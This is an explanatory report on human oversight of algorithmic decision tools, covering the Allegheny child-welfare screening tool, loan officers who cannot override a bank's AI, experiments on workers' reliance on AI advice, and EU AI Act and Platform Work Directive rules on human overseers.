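About 13.5% of Allegheny County's population is Black, but roughly half of the reports involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that racial differences in investigations were smaller with screeners making the decisions than the tool alone would have produced.

In April 2022, the county told the researchers that they had used the wrong files and that one variable did not identify individual children reliably. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis with new data from the county. The main result held, but the accuracy comparison reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than screeners using it, but in the second it was two points less accurate. The researchers concluded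 that they could no longer say which was better.

The follow-up by Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison. Each cell below gives the share of cases investigated, first for Black children and then for the comparison group (white children in one study, reports with no Black child in the other).

| Who decides | Stapleton and colleagues | Fogliato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% and 42.7% | 68% and 59% |
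| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% and 43.1% | 62% and 53% |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% and 50.0% | 66% and 51% |

The hypothetical rule in the first study seems to have required investigating every child the tool rated high-risk, 58% of the total. Screeners investigated fewer, and the extra investigations could have widened the racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and still found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and nine for screeners using it. Screeners responded to the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, and the gap was smaller because they also considered other factors.

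Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They compare screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap between Black and white families had been 10.9 percentage points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. Among the highest-risk reports, where an investigation is usually the default, the tool reduced the gap by 6.0 points, or 65% of the earlier gap in that group. An earlier draft, which the county's 2024 review cites, put that reduction at 83%.

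Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, so they have an interest in the result. The other studies found little or no change in the gap after the launch. However, they covered fewer years, and Fogliato and colleagues' estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate reduction. In Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly results, the overall gap shrank sharply at the launch and then grew again, while the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

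The two sides mostly address different questions. Screeners using the tool can produce a smaller gap than either the tool alone or screeners without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a county choosing between keeping the tool and returning to unaided judgement, while Cheng's is more relevant to one considering limits on overrides.

A smaller gap could still be harmful if it came from leaving more children in danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore measured how often the county dismissed a report about a family that then had a child placed in foster care within six months. This rate fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families after the launch. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These are before-and-after comparisons, but they give no sign that the county narrowed the gap by leaving more Black children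 in danger.

### Why an override rate cannot measure oversight

According to the county's review, supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory flags in an early study. They could have been catching the tool's errors or dismissing its best warnings. For example, if the tool flags 100 families and 20 of the flags are wrong, an office that overrides 25 flags could cancel all 20 wrong ones and 5 correct ones, or 25 correct ones and none of the wrong ones.

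| Wrong flags overridden | Correct flags overridden | Needless investigations | At-risk families dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 7 of 80 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 19 | 24 |

The override rate is 25% in every row. Good oversight depends on how much more often staff override wrong flags than correct ones. In the first row, they override 90% of the wrong flags and 9% of the correct ones. In the second, they override 25% of each, as they would if they chose at random.

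Even the first office may do no better than one that never overrides. It spares 18 families a needless investigation but dismisses seven families in which a child is at risk. If dismissing an at-risk family does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a needless investigation, the county would do better to investigate all 100. This supports making dismissal harder than investigation, as Allegheny County does, but only if the county also counts the harm that investigations do to families.

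A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Staff may have checked an excellent tool's advice and agreed with it, or they may be following a poor tool because they no longer check. They may also have reached the same decision before they saw the score, as the Colorado caseworkers often seem to have done, in which case high adherence shows only that the tool did not change their decisions.

A tool can also help without persuading staff to follow it, and a count of overrides would miss that benefit. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a trial in Larimer County, Colorado, that randomly gave child protection workers access to a risk score. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, and the pattern of results suggests that it freed workers to focus on other important details of the allegations.

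Because planting false scores to test staff would be unethical, a county could instead ask experienced reviewers to judge a random sample of flagged cases without seeing the score or the original decision. The sample should include both flags that staff accepted and flags they overrode, since automation bias shows up only among the accepted ones. Screeners could also record a provisional decision before they run the tool, which would show how often they change their decisions after seeing the score.

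Later outcomes would help the county judge its overrides as a whole, but a single supervisor's record would probably be too short to tell skill from luck.

### The tool's status in 2026

The county still uses the tool. In October 2026, its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the software as supporting screeners' and supervisors' judgement and mentioned no plan to withdraw it. The county has revised the model several times. The July 2019 version, its third, was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

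Some other places have stopped using predictive tools. Oregon adopted a tool inspired by Allegheny County's in 2018 and announced in May 2022 that it would stop using it (Willamette Week, *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk*, 2022). The announcement came shortly after the Associated Press reported the Carnegie Mellon findings on racial disparities. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Illinois had also dropped a predictive tool.

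The American Civil Liberties Union later published an analysis of the Allegheny tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises the analysis's findings as higher investigation rates for Black families and higher risk scores for households with disabled residents. The Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinising the tool. The county's page does not mention that inquiry or any change resulting from it.

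In its 2024 review, the county planned to train new screeners in how the tool works and to consider showing several scores for different outcomes. It also planned to tell screeners which kinds of override tend to improve decisions and which tend to worsen them. To do that well, it will have to find out what happened to the families whose scores were overridden, including those no investigator visited.

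## Blame, reputation and a bank that removed the override

Staff who use these tools usually have to satisfy somebody else, such as a boss, a colleague or a client. Some of Allegheny County's screeners felt pressure to follow the risk score, and Duke's nurses had to defend alerts to doctors. This pressure can change how often people follow a tool even if its accuracy stays the same. It can continue after an employer stops letting staff override the tool, as it did at a German bank that let software decide who got a loan.

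### Loan officers who could explain but not decide

The bank, which has about 135,000 employees, began using an AI tool to make its loan decisions in 2017. Until then, officers had followed fixed rules, such as no loans for unemployed customers, but could approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate. Now an officer enters the customer's details and clicks "make a decision". The software either approves the loan and sets the terms, or rejects it and produces a page of bullet points giving reasons. Officers can't override the decision.

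In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) describe what happened next. Between January 2019 and January 2025, Mayer spent about 31 days observing the bank's work and spoke to 55 loan officers and 15 customers. Officers still had to explain and justify each decision to the customer. The study doesn't report that they also had to answer for loans that customers failed to repay, which would be a broader duty.

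The software's reasons often made no sense to the officers. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the system rejected for an "unstable financial situation". Officers worried that if they admitted they couldn't explain such a decision, customers would see no point in visiting a branch. Many therefore kept the screen turned away and gave reasons of their own, such as a poor credit history or a new income threshold due to inflation. "How should the customer know?" one asked. Mayer and colleagues call this "masking".

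In one meeting, an officer blamed a rejection on the customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the officer insisted there must be an entry the customer didn't know about. Customers rarely argued, because they assumed the officer knew best. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which describes the same research, reports that some customers noticed the officers' uncertainty and some moved to another bank.

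A made-up reason can also hide a mistake. Suppose an officer types a monthly income of €3,500 as €350, and the software rejects the loan because the income is too low. If the officer gives that reason, the customer will object and the officer can find the typing error. If the officer blames the customer's credit history instead, the customer will check a record that has no errors. The bank loses a good loan, and its records show only that staff followed the system every time.

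The officers had to defend decisions they could not change. A bank could keep automatic decisions and still reduce this problem by letting officers correct the data and send doubtful cases to somebody who can reverse the decision. An officer could then admit that a reason looked wrong and offer to do something about it.

### Seed sorters and recruiters

Mayer and colleagues compared the bank with two other workplaces where staff had to present AI decisions that they couldn't easily overrule. How staff presented the decisions depended on whether their audience respected their expertise and how often staff and audience met.

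| | Loan officers | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| Audience valued their expertise | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Contact | Usually one meeting | Continual | Continual |
| First response | Hid the AI's reasons | Hid the AI's reasons | Displayed the AI's scores |
| Later response | No change | Learned to interpret the AI's images | Redesigned the AI's reports |

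The seed sorters worked for a plant-breeding company whose new machines evaluated and sorted seeds in one step. At first they told supply chain managers that a batch had failed because of its colour, whether or not the machine had rejected it for that reason. The managers complained because they needed to know exactly what was wrong with a batch to decide which country to send it to. The sorters then studied the machine's images and ran small research projects to find out how features in the images related to growth in the field. Managers began to use the sorters' new explanations to answer buyers' complaints.

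The recruiters, at a global consumer goods company, had the opposite problem. Senior managers thought they were better than the recruiters at judging who would succeed in the business, and the recruiters' appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview. So the recruiters welcomed the AI and put its personality scores in their presentations. One manager asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. A recruiter said it was low, but the manager found that hard to understand without a comparison. The recruiters spent four months working with developers on a report that compared each candidate with the company's high and low performers. Managers then relied on the scores more, and one gave a candidate's top score as a reason to hire her.

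The recruiters persuaded their audience, but that doesn't mean the AI chose good candidates. One recruiter admitted to having "no clue why these traits were chosen", so the senior managers may have acquired automation bias. The seed sorters had a better check. One sometimes disagreed with the machine and later heard from buyers that the seed was good. Loan officers get no such feedback about the customers the software rejects, since nobody finds out whether those customers would have repaid. ESMT Berlin describes a theoretical model by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which people may keep overriding a machine without being averse to it, because their work can prevent them from learning whether its decisions are better than theirs.

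Three workplaces are too few to establish that the audience caused these differences. The tasks also differed, since a seed sorter can inspect the seed itself, whereas a loan officer has to judge what a customer will do in the future.

### Drivers who answer for the route

Drivers for Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service run by Hyundai, work in front of their passengers. Software matches passengers to shared rides and sets the route and the order of stops. It is designed to serve the whole group efficiently, so a correct decision can still send one passenger on a long detour.

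Sohn, Kwak and colleagues interviewed 16 of these drivers for *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) about the effort of making such decisions acceptable. When a detour appears on the screen, drivers watch the passenger in the mirror to judge whether they will complain. They apologise for delays they didn't cause. They have little access to the software's reasons, so they put together a plausible explanation, such as another passenger joining. They also take shortcuts or let people out near the official stop, and one admitted speeding to make up for lost time.

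Almost none of this effort appears in the company's records. The system may log a changed route but not the reason, so a driver who was helping a passenger can look disobedient. Passengers' ratings also count towards drivers' evaluations, so drivers risk a bad rating if they follow an unpopular detour and a record of non-compliance if they don't.

Sohn and colleagues warn against making this work another thing to measure, which seems right for apologies and glances in the mirror. Route changes are different because the system already records them. A button for "passenger asked to get out here" would add the missing reason, and the company could leave ratings out of a driver's evaluation when the software had added a long detour. The study doesn't show how much these changes would help, since it covers one service and relies on what drivers said in interviews. It does suggest that software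 can save an operator planning time while giving drivers more work that nobody counts.

### Workers who hide their reliance on AI

The bank's officers hid the AI's role from customers, but people who can choose whether to follow a tool can also hide their reliance on it by overriding it. Almog tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026) on Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. In July 2025 he hired 450 US workers to choose which of 16 categories matched the object in each of 50 blurred images. Workers answered first and then saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it or keep their own.

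Each worker earned $10, and 30% would get a second job at double the rate. A human resources (HR) specialist scored the workers to help decide who returned. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate at the same task, again with the AI's help.

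| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% (difference not significant) |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

For every 100 images, workers whose reliance was visible accepted about four fewer recommendations and got almost three fewer answers right. They did not become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Almog found about the same loss when he cancelled 14% of the other group's switches at random.

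He also tested a remedy. Half of the workers whose reliance was visible learned that the HR specialist had received assurances about their good record on Upwork. This made no difference to their reliance or accuracy. Some workers said that the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they chose one sentence to emphasise in public feedback on their profile, about their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. Among workers who expected the feedback to mention their AI use, 25.8% chose confidence, compared with 11.9% of those whose reliance was hidden. However, the instructions reminded the first group that heavy reliance might worry employers, which may have prompted that choice.

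The fear of a penalty was realistic. Almog asked 93 returning workers to score profiles of other workers, and based part of their pay on the accuracy of a worker they had scored highly. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, while each extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36 points.

Almog's model shows what a penalty does to a worker's choices. The worker should switch to the AI's answer when

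*p* < *κ* − *λ*,

where *p* is the worker's confidence in their own answer, *κ* is the AI's accuracy and *λ* is the penalty for switching, measured in accuracy. With no penalty, a worker should switch whenever they are less than 85% sure. With a penalty of 0.36, they should switch only when they are less than 49% sure. A worker who is 60% sure that a blurred animal is a cat should therefore keep that answer when the AI recommends "dog", although switching would raise the chance of being right by 25 percentage points.

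The penalty may be reasonable. If two workers both finish with 80% accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more right without help. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) develops a model in which this inference causes overriding. Low-skill workers have worse information than the algorithm and should always follow it, while high-skill workers should sometimes override it. Always following the algorithm therefore suggests low skill, so low-skill workers override it to avoid looking unskilled. But Almog's evaluators were choosing somebody to work with the AI, so a worker's ability without it should have mattered less to them.

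Overriding was especially harmful to accuracy in this task because no worker was more accurate than the AI and workers had little information it lacked. A store manager who knows about a street fair might lose less accuracy by relying on their own judgement. Almog expects the effect to be larger in ordinary jobs, where the criteria for success are vaguer. But it could be smaller, because a boss who has worked with someone for years has less to learn from how often they use AI.

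### Managers who penalise a better decision

An experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam found pressure in the other direction. According to their press release on ResponseSource, *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, laboratory participants received an AI recommendation and either followed it or made their own decision. Other participants acted as managers and paid them a bonus. The experiment varied whether managers could see all of the recommendations, only one or none.

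Managers paid people less for overriding the AI's advice, even when the override was justified and led to a better result. Decision-makers responded by following advice they had reason to think was wrong, and their decisions got worse. Gaskell adds in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that managers were especially likely to impose the penalty when an override turned out badly.

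Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the penalty, so the strength of this pressure can't be compared with that in Almog's experiment. The press release also says the results clearly show over-reliance on AI in many organisations, which a laboratory experiment can't establish.

Even a modest penalty could discourage good overrides if it is larger after a bad result. Suppose a manager pays these bonuses:

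| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Employee followed the tool | $10 | $6 |
| Employee overrode it | $9 | $2 |

In one case, the tool has a 60% chance of being right and the employee, who has information the tool lacks, has a 70% chance. Following the tool earns the employee an average of $8.40, and overriding it earns $6.90. The employee would have to be more than 91% sure of being right before an override paid better. The bonuses therefore give the employee a reason to make the worse decision, though the manager may think they reward good results because a good result always earns more than a bad one.

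### Why adherence doesn't reveal belief

Both experiments' results can hold, because the evaluators had different tasks. Almog's evaluators judged a worker's ability from totals for a whole job, while Kremer and colleagues' managers decided what to pay for decisions already made. An employee may reasonably fear both that following a tool too often will make them look dispensable and that one failed override will get them blamed. The order of events may matter too. Almog's workers had to give their own answer first, so following the AI meant visibly changing their minds. When a tool's recommendation comes first, as with a draft roster, following it attracts no attention but overriding it does. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

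Relationships with colleagues can also influence overrides. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes research on managers who could choose whether to follow an algorithm's ratings of their staff. Managers sometimes departed from the ratings to protect workplace relationships, so those overrides are little evidence of whether they thought the ratings were accurate.

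Opposite pressures on staff can leave the override rate unchanged. Suppose a store manager thinks that 30 of 100 draft rosters are wrong. Fear of blame leads the manager to accept 12 of those, and a wish to look knowledgeable leads them to change 12 of the 70 they think are fine. Adherence is 70%, the same as if the manager had followed their own judgement, but 24 of the 100 decisions go against it. This makes override rates even harder to interpret than they were in Allegheny County, where the difficulty was telling good overrides from bad ones.

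Staff could record provisional decisions before seeing the system's output, as Allegheny County's screeners could before seeing a score, and these would show what staff believe. The firm would have to hide them from whoever decides pay and promotion, or staff would shape them to please that person. It could also copy Almog's design and let supervisors see individual override records in a random half of its shops. If staff followed the system at different rates in the two halves, supervisors' access to the records would be affecting staff decisions.

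### Judging a decision by what the person knew

Rewarding staff for following the system's advice encourages them to follow it even when it is bad, and Amazon's planned target of fewer manual interventions would have done that. Rewarding independence would encourage pointless overrides. Judging each decision by its result punishes people for bad luck, although it seems fairer.

Take the manager who expects a street fair and adds two cashiers, at a cost of $120. There is an 80% chance that the fair will go ahead, in which case the extra cashiers will save $400 in lost profit. The override is worth an average of

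0.8 × $400 − $120 = $200.

On one Saturday in five, though, rain cancels the fair and the shop wastes $120. The override was still a good decision, and a manager who knew about the fair but followed the tool anyway would have chosen badly even if rain then made the tool look right.

To judge decisions this way, the evaluator needs the manager's reason and the facts available at the time, recorded before anyone knows the result. The evaluator should also review decisions to follow the tool, because if only overrides require an explanation, following the tool becomes the safe choice whatever the manager knows. Ideally, the evaluator would judge the decision before learning the result or which option the tool recommended. Gaskell quotes similar advice from the researchers who ran the penalty experiment, who want managers to have better ways to evaluate the reasons for an override.

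Judging decisions by the reasons given for them also has a weakness, because people can invent good reasons. Tapestry's allocators sincerely believed their explanations for sales figures and were often wrong, and the bank's officers gave customers reasons they knew might be false. An evaluator can check whether there was a fair, but that won't show whether the manager judged its importance correctly. To assess the manager's judgment, the firm needs results from enough similar decisions for good and bad luck to roughly even out.

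Some evidence also supports holding staff accountable for results over a longer period. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) reports that automation bias was less common when study participants were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In Almog's experiment, too, workers did best when the evaluator saw only their accuracy.

This is a problem for override logs, which show how each person uses a tool. Almog suggests making individual choices less visible, but a firm that kept no log would lose its best record of where the tool goes wrong. A firm could instead give the full log to the analysts who improve the tool, and give supervisors only each person's results over several months and a small sample of decisions to review. Supervisors would still need to see individual entries after a serious failure, so the firm should tell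 staff in advance when that can happen.

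## What law and labour agreements require of human overseers

Most of the employers described so far could decide whether staff may override a tool. The European Union's AI Act will limit that choice for some of them. From December 2027, employers that use certain AI systems to manage staff must give trained people the authority to intervene. Labour law and union contracts can go further, for instance by protecting people who override a tool from punishment.

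### Which scheduling tools count as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The employment entry covers AI intended for decisions about the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal. It also covers AI that monitors or evaluates workers, or that allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. These systems are included because they can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights, according to *Recital 57* of the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

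Whether a scheduling tool is high-risk depends largely on which facts about workers it uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a retail or logistics company's scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and how often they decline offers, and gives the most important shifts to those at the top. Under the guidelines, allocating tasks only by stated availability, a forklift permit or distance from a delivery doesn't count as using personal traits.

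Tools like those in earlier sections would probably fall on different sides of the line if employers used them in the EU.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse tool that moves people by headcount and package volume | Probably not | Uses nothing about individual behaviour |
| The same tool using each worker's speed | Probably | Allocates work by individual performance |
| Nurse scheduler that predicts each nurse's capacity from fatigue and workload | Probably | Assesses individual traits |
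| Shop scheduler that uses only availability and skills | Unclear | May still decide how many paid hours somebody gets |
| Software that decides personal loans | Yes | Annex III lists creditworthiness separately |
| Software that prices coats or stocks car parts | No | Makes decisions about goods |

The shop scheduler is a hard case. The draft excludes day-to-day decisions, such as when someone takes lunch during an assigned shift, but a part-time cashier who gets 12 hours instead of 20 loses 40% of her pay.

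A vendor can't avoid the high-risk category just by leaving the final decision to a manager, because according to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. A vendor can claim an exemption for a system that only prepares for a decision, such as by looking up the relevant rules, but not for one that recommends what to do in a particular case. A system that profiles individuals is never exempt. Most advisory tools that fall within the employment entry will therefore be high-risk.

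An override log could also create a high-risk system where there wasn't one. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that tells couriers where demand will be high. It isn't high-risk, partly because the platform neither penalises couriers who ignore the tips nor records who did. But the draft treats AI that assesses workers for declining shifts as evaluating their behaviour. If a retailer used AI to rank managers by how closely they followed its staffing tool, the ranking software would probably be high-risk even if the staffing tool were not.

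The Commission published these guidelines as a draft in May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the draft isn't binding and the final version is due by the end of the year.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments officially titled *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The EU said it did so because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

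| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, including those for managing workers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, says the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. One part already in force, on "AI literacy", originally required employers to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. Since the Omnibus, employers have to take measures to support staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

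The Omnibus also exempts many older systems from the high-risk duties. If a vendor first sells a scheduler in the EU before 2 December 2027, the duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers further copies of the same model, so a private retailer could install an unchanged 2026 scheduler in 2029 and still be exempt. Public authorities get no such permanent exemption.

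This could matter to the German bank whose loan officers can't override its software. The bank began using the software in 2017, so it might never have to comply if it keeps the design much the same. It is less clear whether an employer would have to comply if it started limiting overrides on an old system. Adding a lock on overrides might count as a design change, but switching on one that the vendor had already built in doesn't seem to.

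### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act mainly governs how high-risk systems are designed. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, such a system must let its overseers understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. It must also let them decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

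This power is limited because overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and because the purpose of oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A manager who takes a nurse off a sixth night in a row is serving that purpose, while one who wants an extra cashier because queues reduce sales is pursuing a different aim.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out employers' duties under the EU AI Act. An employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious risk, it must suspend use of the system and alert the vendor and the authorities. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for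 small and medium-sized firms.

An employer that controls the data going into the system must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A supermarket that leaves Maria's old availability on file for months might struggle to show this, although the article doesn't require every record to be correct.

Article 26 also requires the employer to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs might show that a manager changed a roster at 10:14 but not why, so they do not replace an override log. An employer that keeps only the automatic logs could pass an inspection but be unable to tell good overrides from bad ones.

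Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to ask their opinion. Dream-Shift's Italian hospital went well beyond this by letting nurses negotiate over draft rosters.

Neither article gives every user of the tool the power to override it. The employer may organise its own oversight if it carries out the measures the vendor has specified. The German bank could therefore keep its loan officers' screens locked and authorise a central team to reverse decisions.

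### An employer that caps overrides

Suppose a supermarket chain buys a newly designed scheduler in 2028 that ranks staff by punctuality and ratings, which makes it high-risk. Store managers, the named overseers, change 30 of every 100 rosters. Head office wants to limit them to 10 in every 100, a milder version of what Amazon's planners wanted. No court has yet applied Articles 14 and 26 to such a case, so the table gives the most natural reading of the text.

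| What the chain does | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asks managers for a reason and records it | Compatible | The manager can still override |
| Caps changes made for sales reasons, but not those made for safety, rest or discrimination | Probably compatible | Fits the purpose of oversight |
| Caps all changes, but a trained duty manager can lift the cap at once | Probably compatible | Somebody with authority can still act |
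| Caps all changes and answers requests the next day | Doubtful | The shift may be over |
| Cuts managers' bonuses for each override | Doubtful | Managers have authority but pay for using it |
| Caps all changes with no exceptions | Barred | Nobody can reverse the eleventh bad roster |
| Locks every roster | Barred | Nobody can reverse any |

The strict cap fails because of the words "in any particular situation". A manager who has used up her ten changes by the 20th of the month can't correct the roster when the software gives a worker too little rest on the 21st. A cap also encourages managers to save changes for later and let through some rosters they believe are wrong.

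A cap's effect on accuracy depends on the managers. In the example from the first section, the tool was right on 80 of 100 rosters, and good managers raised that to 89 by overriding 30, including 18 the tool got wrong. If a cap allowed only a random ten of those 30 overrides, an average of six would be on rosters the tool got wrong, and the number of correct rosters would be 83. If the managers could tell which cases were clearest and used all ten overrides on tool errors, it would be 87. For managers who override at random, the same cap would raise the number from 77 to 79. The table's verdicts are the same for both groups because Article 14 protects the ability to override whether or not people use it well.

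The chain might argue that its store managers are not the overseers, and instead name five people at head office with full authority over the rosters of 400 stores. Each would be responsible for 80 rosters a week, or one every half hour in a 40-hour week. Half an hour might be enough to check rest periods, but nobody at head office would know about Maria's class. A regulator would have to decide whether the five people had the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

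### Staff who ignore a sound tool

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, especially when a system recommends a decision for a person to make. The article has no equivalent warning about relying too little on a good system.

Other duties cover part of the gap. A manager who knows that a forecast already includes weather is less likely to correct for it again, and both articles call for overseers to have this kind of understanding. The vendor could also tell managers in its instructions not to adjust the forecast for weather. The employer must follow those instructions, so it would then have a legal reason to stop such changes. But neither article requires an employer to find out how often its managers' overrides make decisions worse.

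The Act arguably need not cover managers who ignore the software. It regulates risks from AI, and a manager who ignores the software is in roughly the same position as before her employer bought it. Other laws on working time and discrimination still apply to the roster she writes.

Ignoring a sound tool can harm the rights the Act is meant to protect. At the Taiwanese hospital, junior nurses' excess share of night shifts almost disappeared after the hospital introduced the software. If the figures are right, a ward manager who rewrote the software's drafts from habit could bring the old unfairness back. An employer could reasonably treat this risk as part of oversight because it arises while the system is in use, but Article 14 does not say so explicitly.

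### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like these work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are bad at the job these policies give them, since they defer to wrong recommendations, override correct ones, and often can't tell which is which. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of whoever chose to buy the tool.

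Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. He wrote about government, but the argument also applies to an employer that blames a store manager for accepting a bad roster.

Others share some of his doubts. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports the view that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a model reached its result. Cuffari (2026), in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges*, describes hospitals that require nurses to verify AI recommendations, which adds to the work the software was supposed to reduce. In the same article, Joe-Ann Fergus of the Massachusetts Nurses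 Association warns that clinicians who have lost the skill to question the output may face liability for it.

However, people sometimes oversee tools well. Allegheny County's call screeners investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, because they could read the report and the family's records themselves. This supports a narrower version of Green's first argument, that oversight fails when overseers have no independent way to see the facts. The Upwork workers, for example, had only a blurred image and the AI's answer.

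The AI Act also answers part of the second argument. Green worried that adding a person would let a bad tool into use, but under the Commission's draft a vendor can't escape the high-risk category by adding one. Vendors of high-risk systems must also meet separate requirements on risk management, data quality and accuracy, however good the human overseer is.

Removing the human isn't a good alternative either, and Green doesn't propose it. Staff at the German bank had no override, so nobody in the branch could correct a mistake even when an officer noticed it.

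His demand for evidence is harder to meet. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent and trained, which an employer can show with certificates. The Act doesn't require employers to test whether overseers' reviews improve rosters, loan decisions or diagnoses, though they could do so with the kind of randomised comparison that the car-parts retailer and Zalando ran.

### Platform workers' right to a human decision

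The EU has stricter rules for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which assign work through apps. About 43 million people in the EU work this way (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The Platform Work Directive, officially Directive (EU) 2024/2831, introduced the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*.

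Under Article 10 of the directive, a platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems, and they must have the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection. If the supermarket chain were a platform, its plan to cut managers' bonuses for each override would be much harder to defend.

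Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a human review of a decision that affects them. The platform must normally answer review requests within two weeks. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how its systems' decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part. This evaluation comes closer to Green's demand for evidence than the AI Act's duty to monitor does, although it takes place after the system is in use.

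A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most countries are late. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as countries that met it. Lithuania appears to be the fourth, since a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), tags it together with the other three. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules swiftly and in full (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Until a country does so, its couriers generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform in court.

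### German works councils

In Germany, staff can have a say over scheduling software without waiting for 2027, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. The Act lets countries keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and allow collective agreements that do so, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

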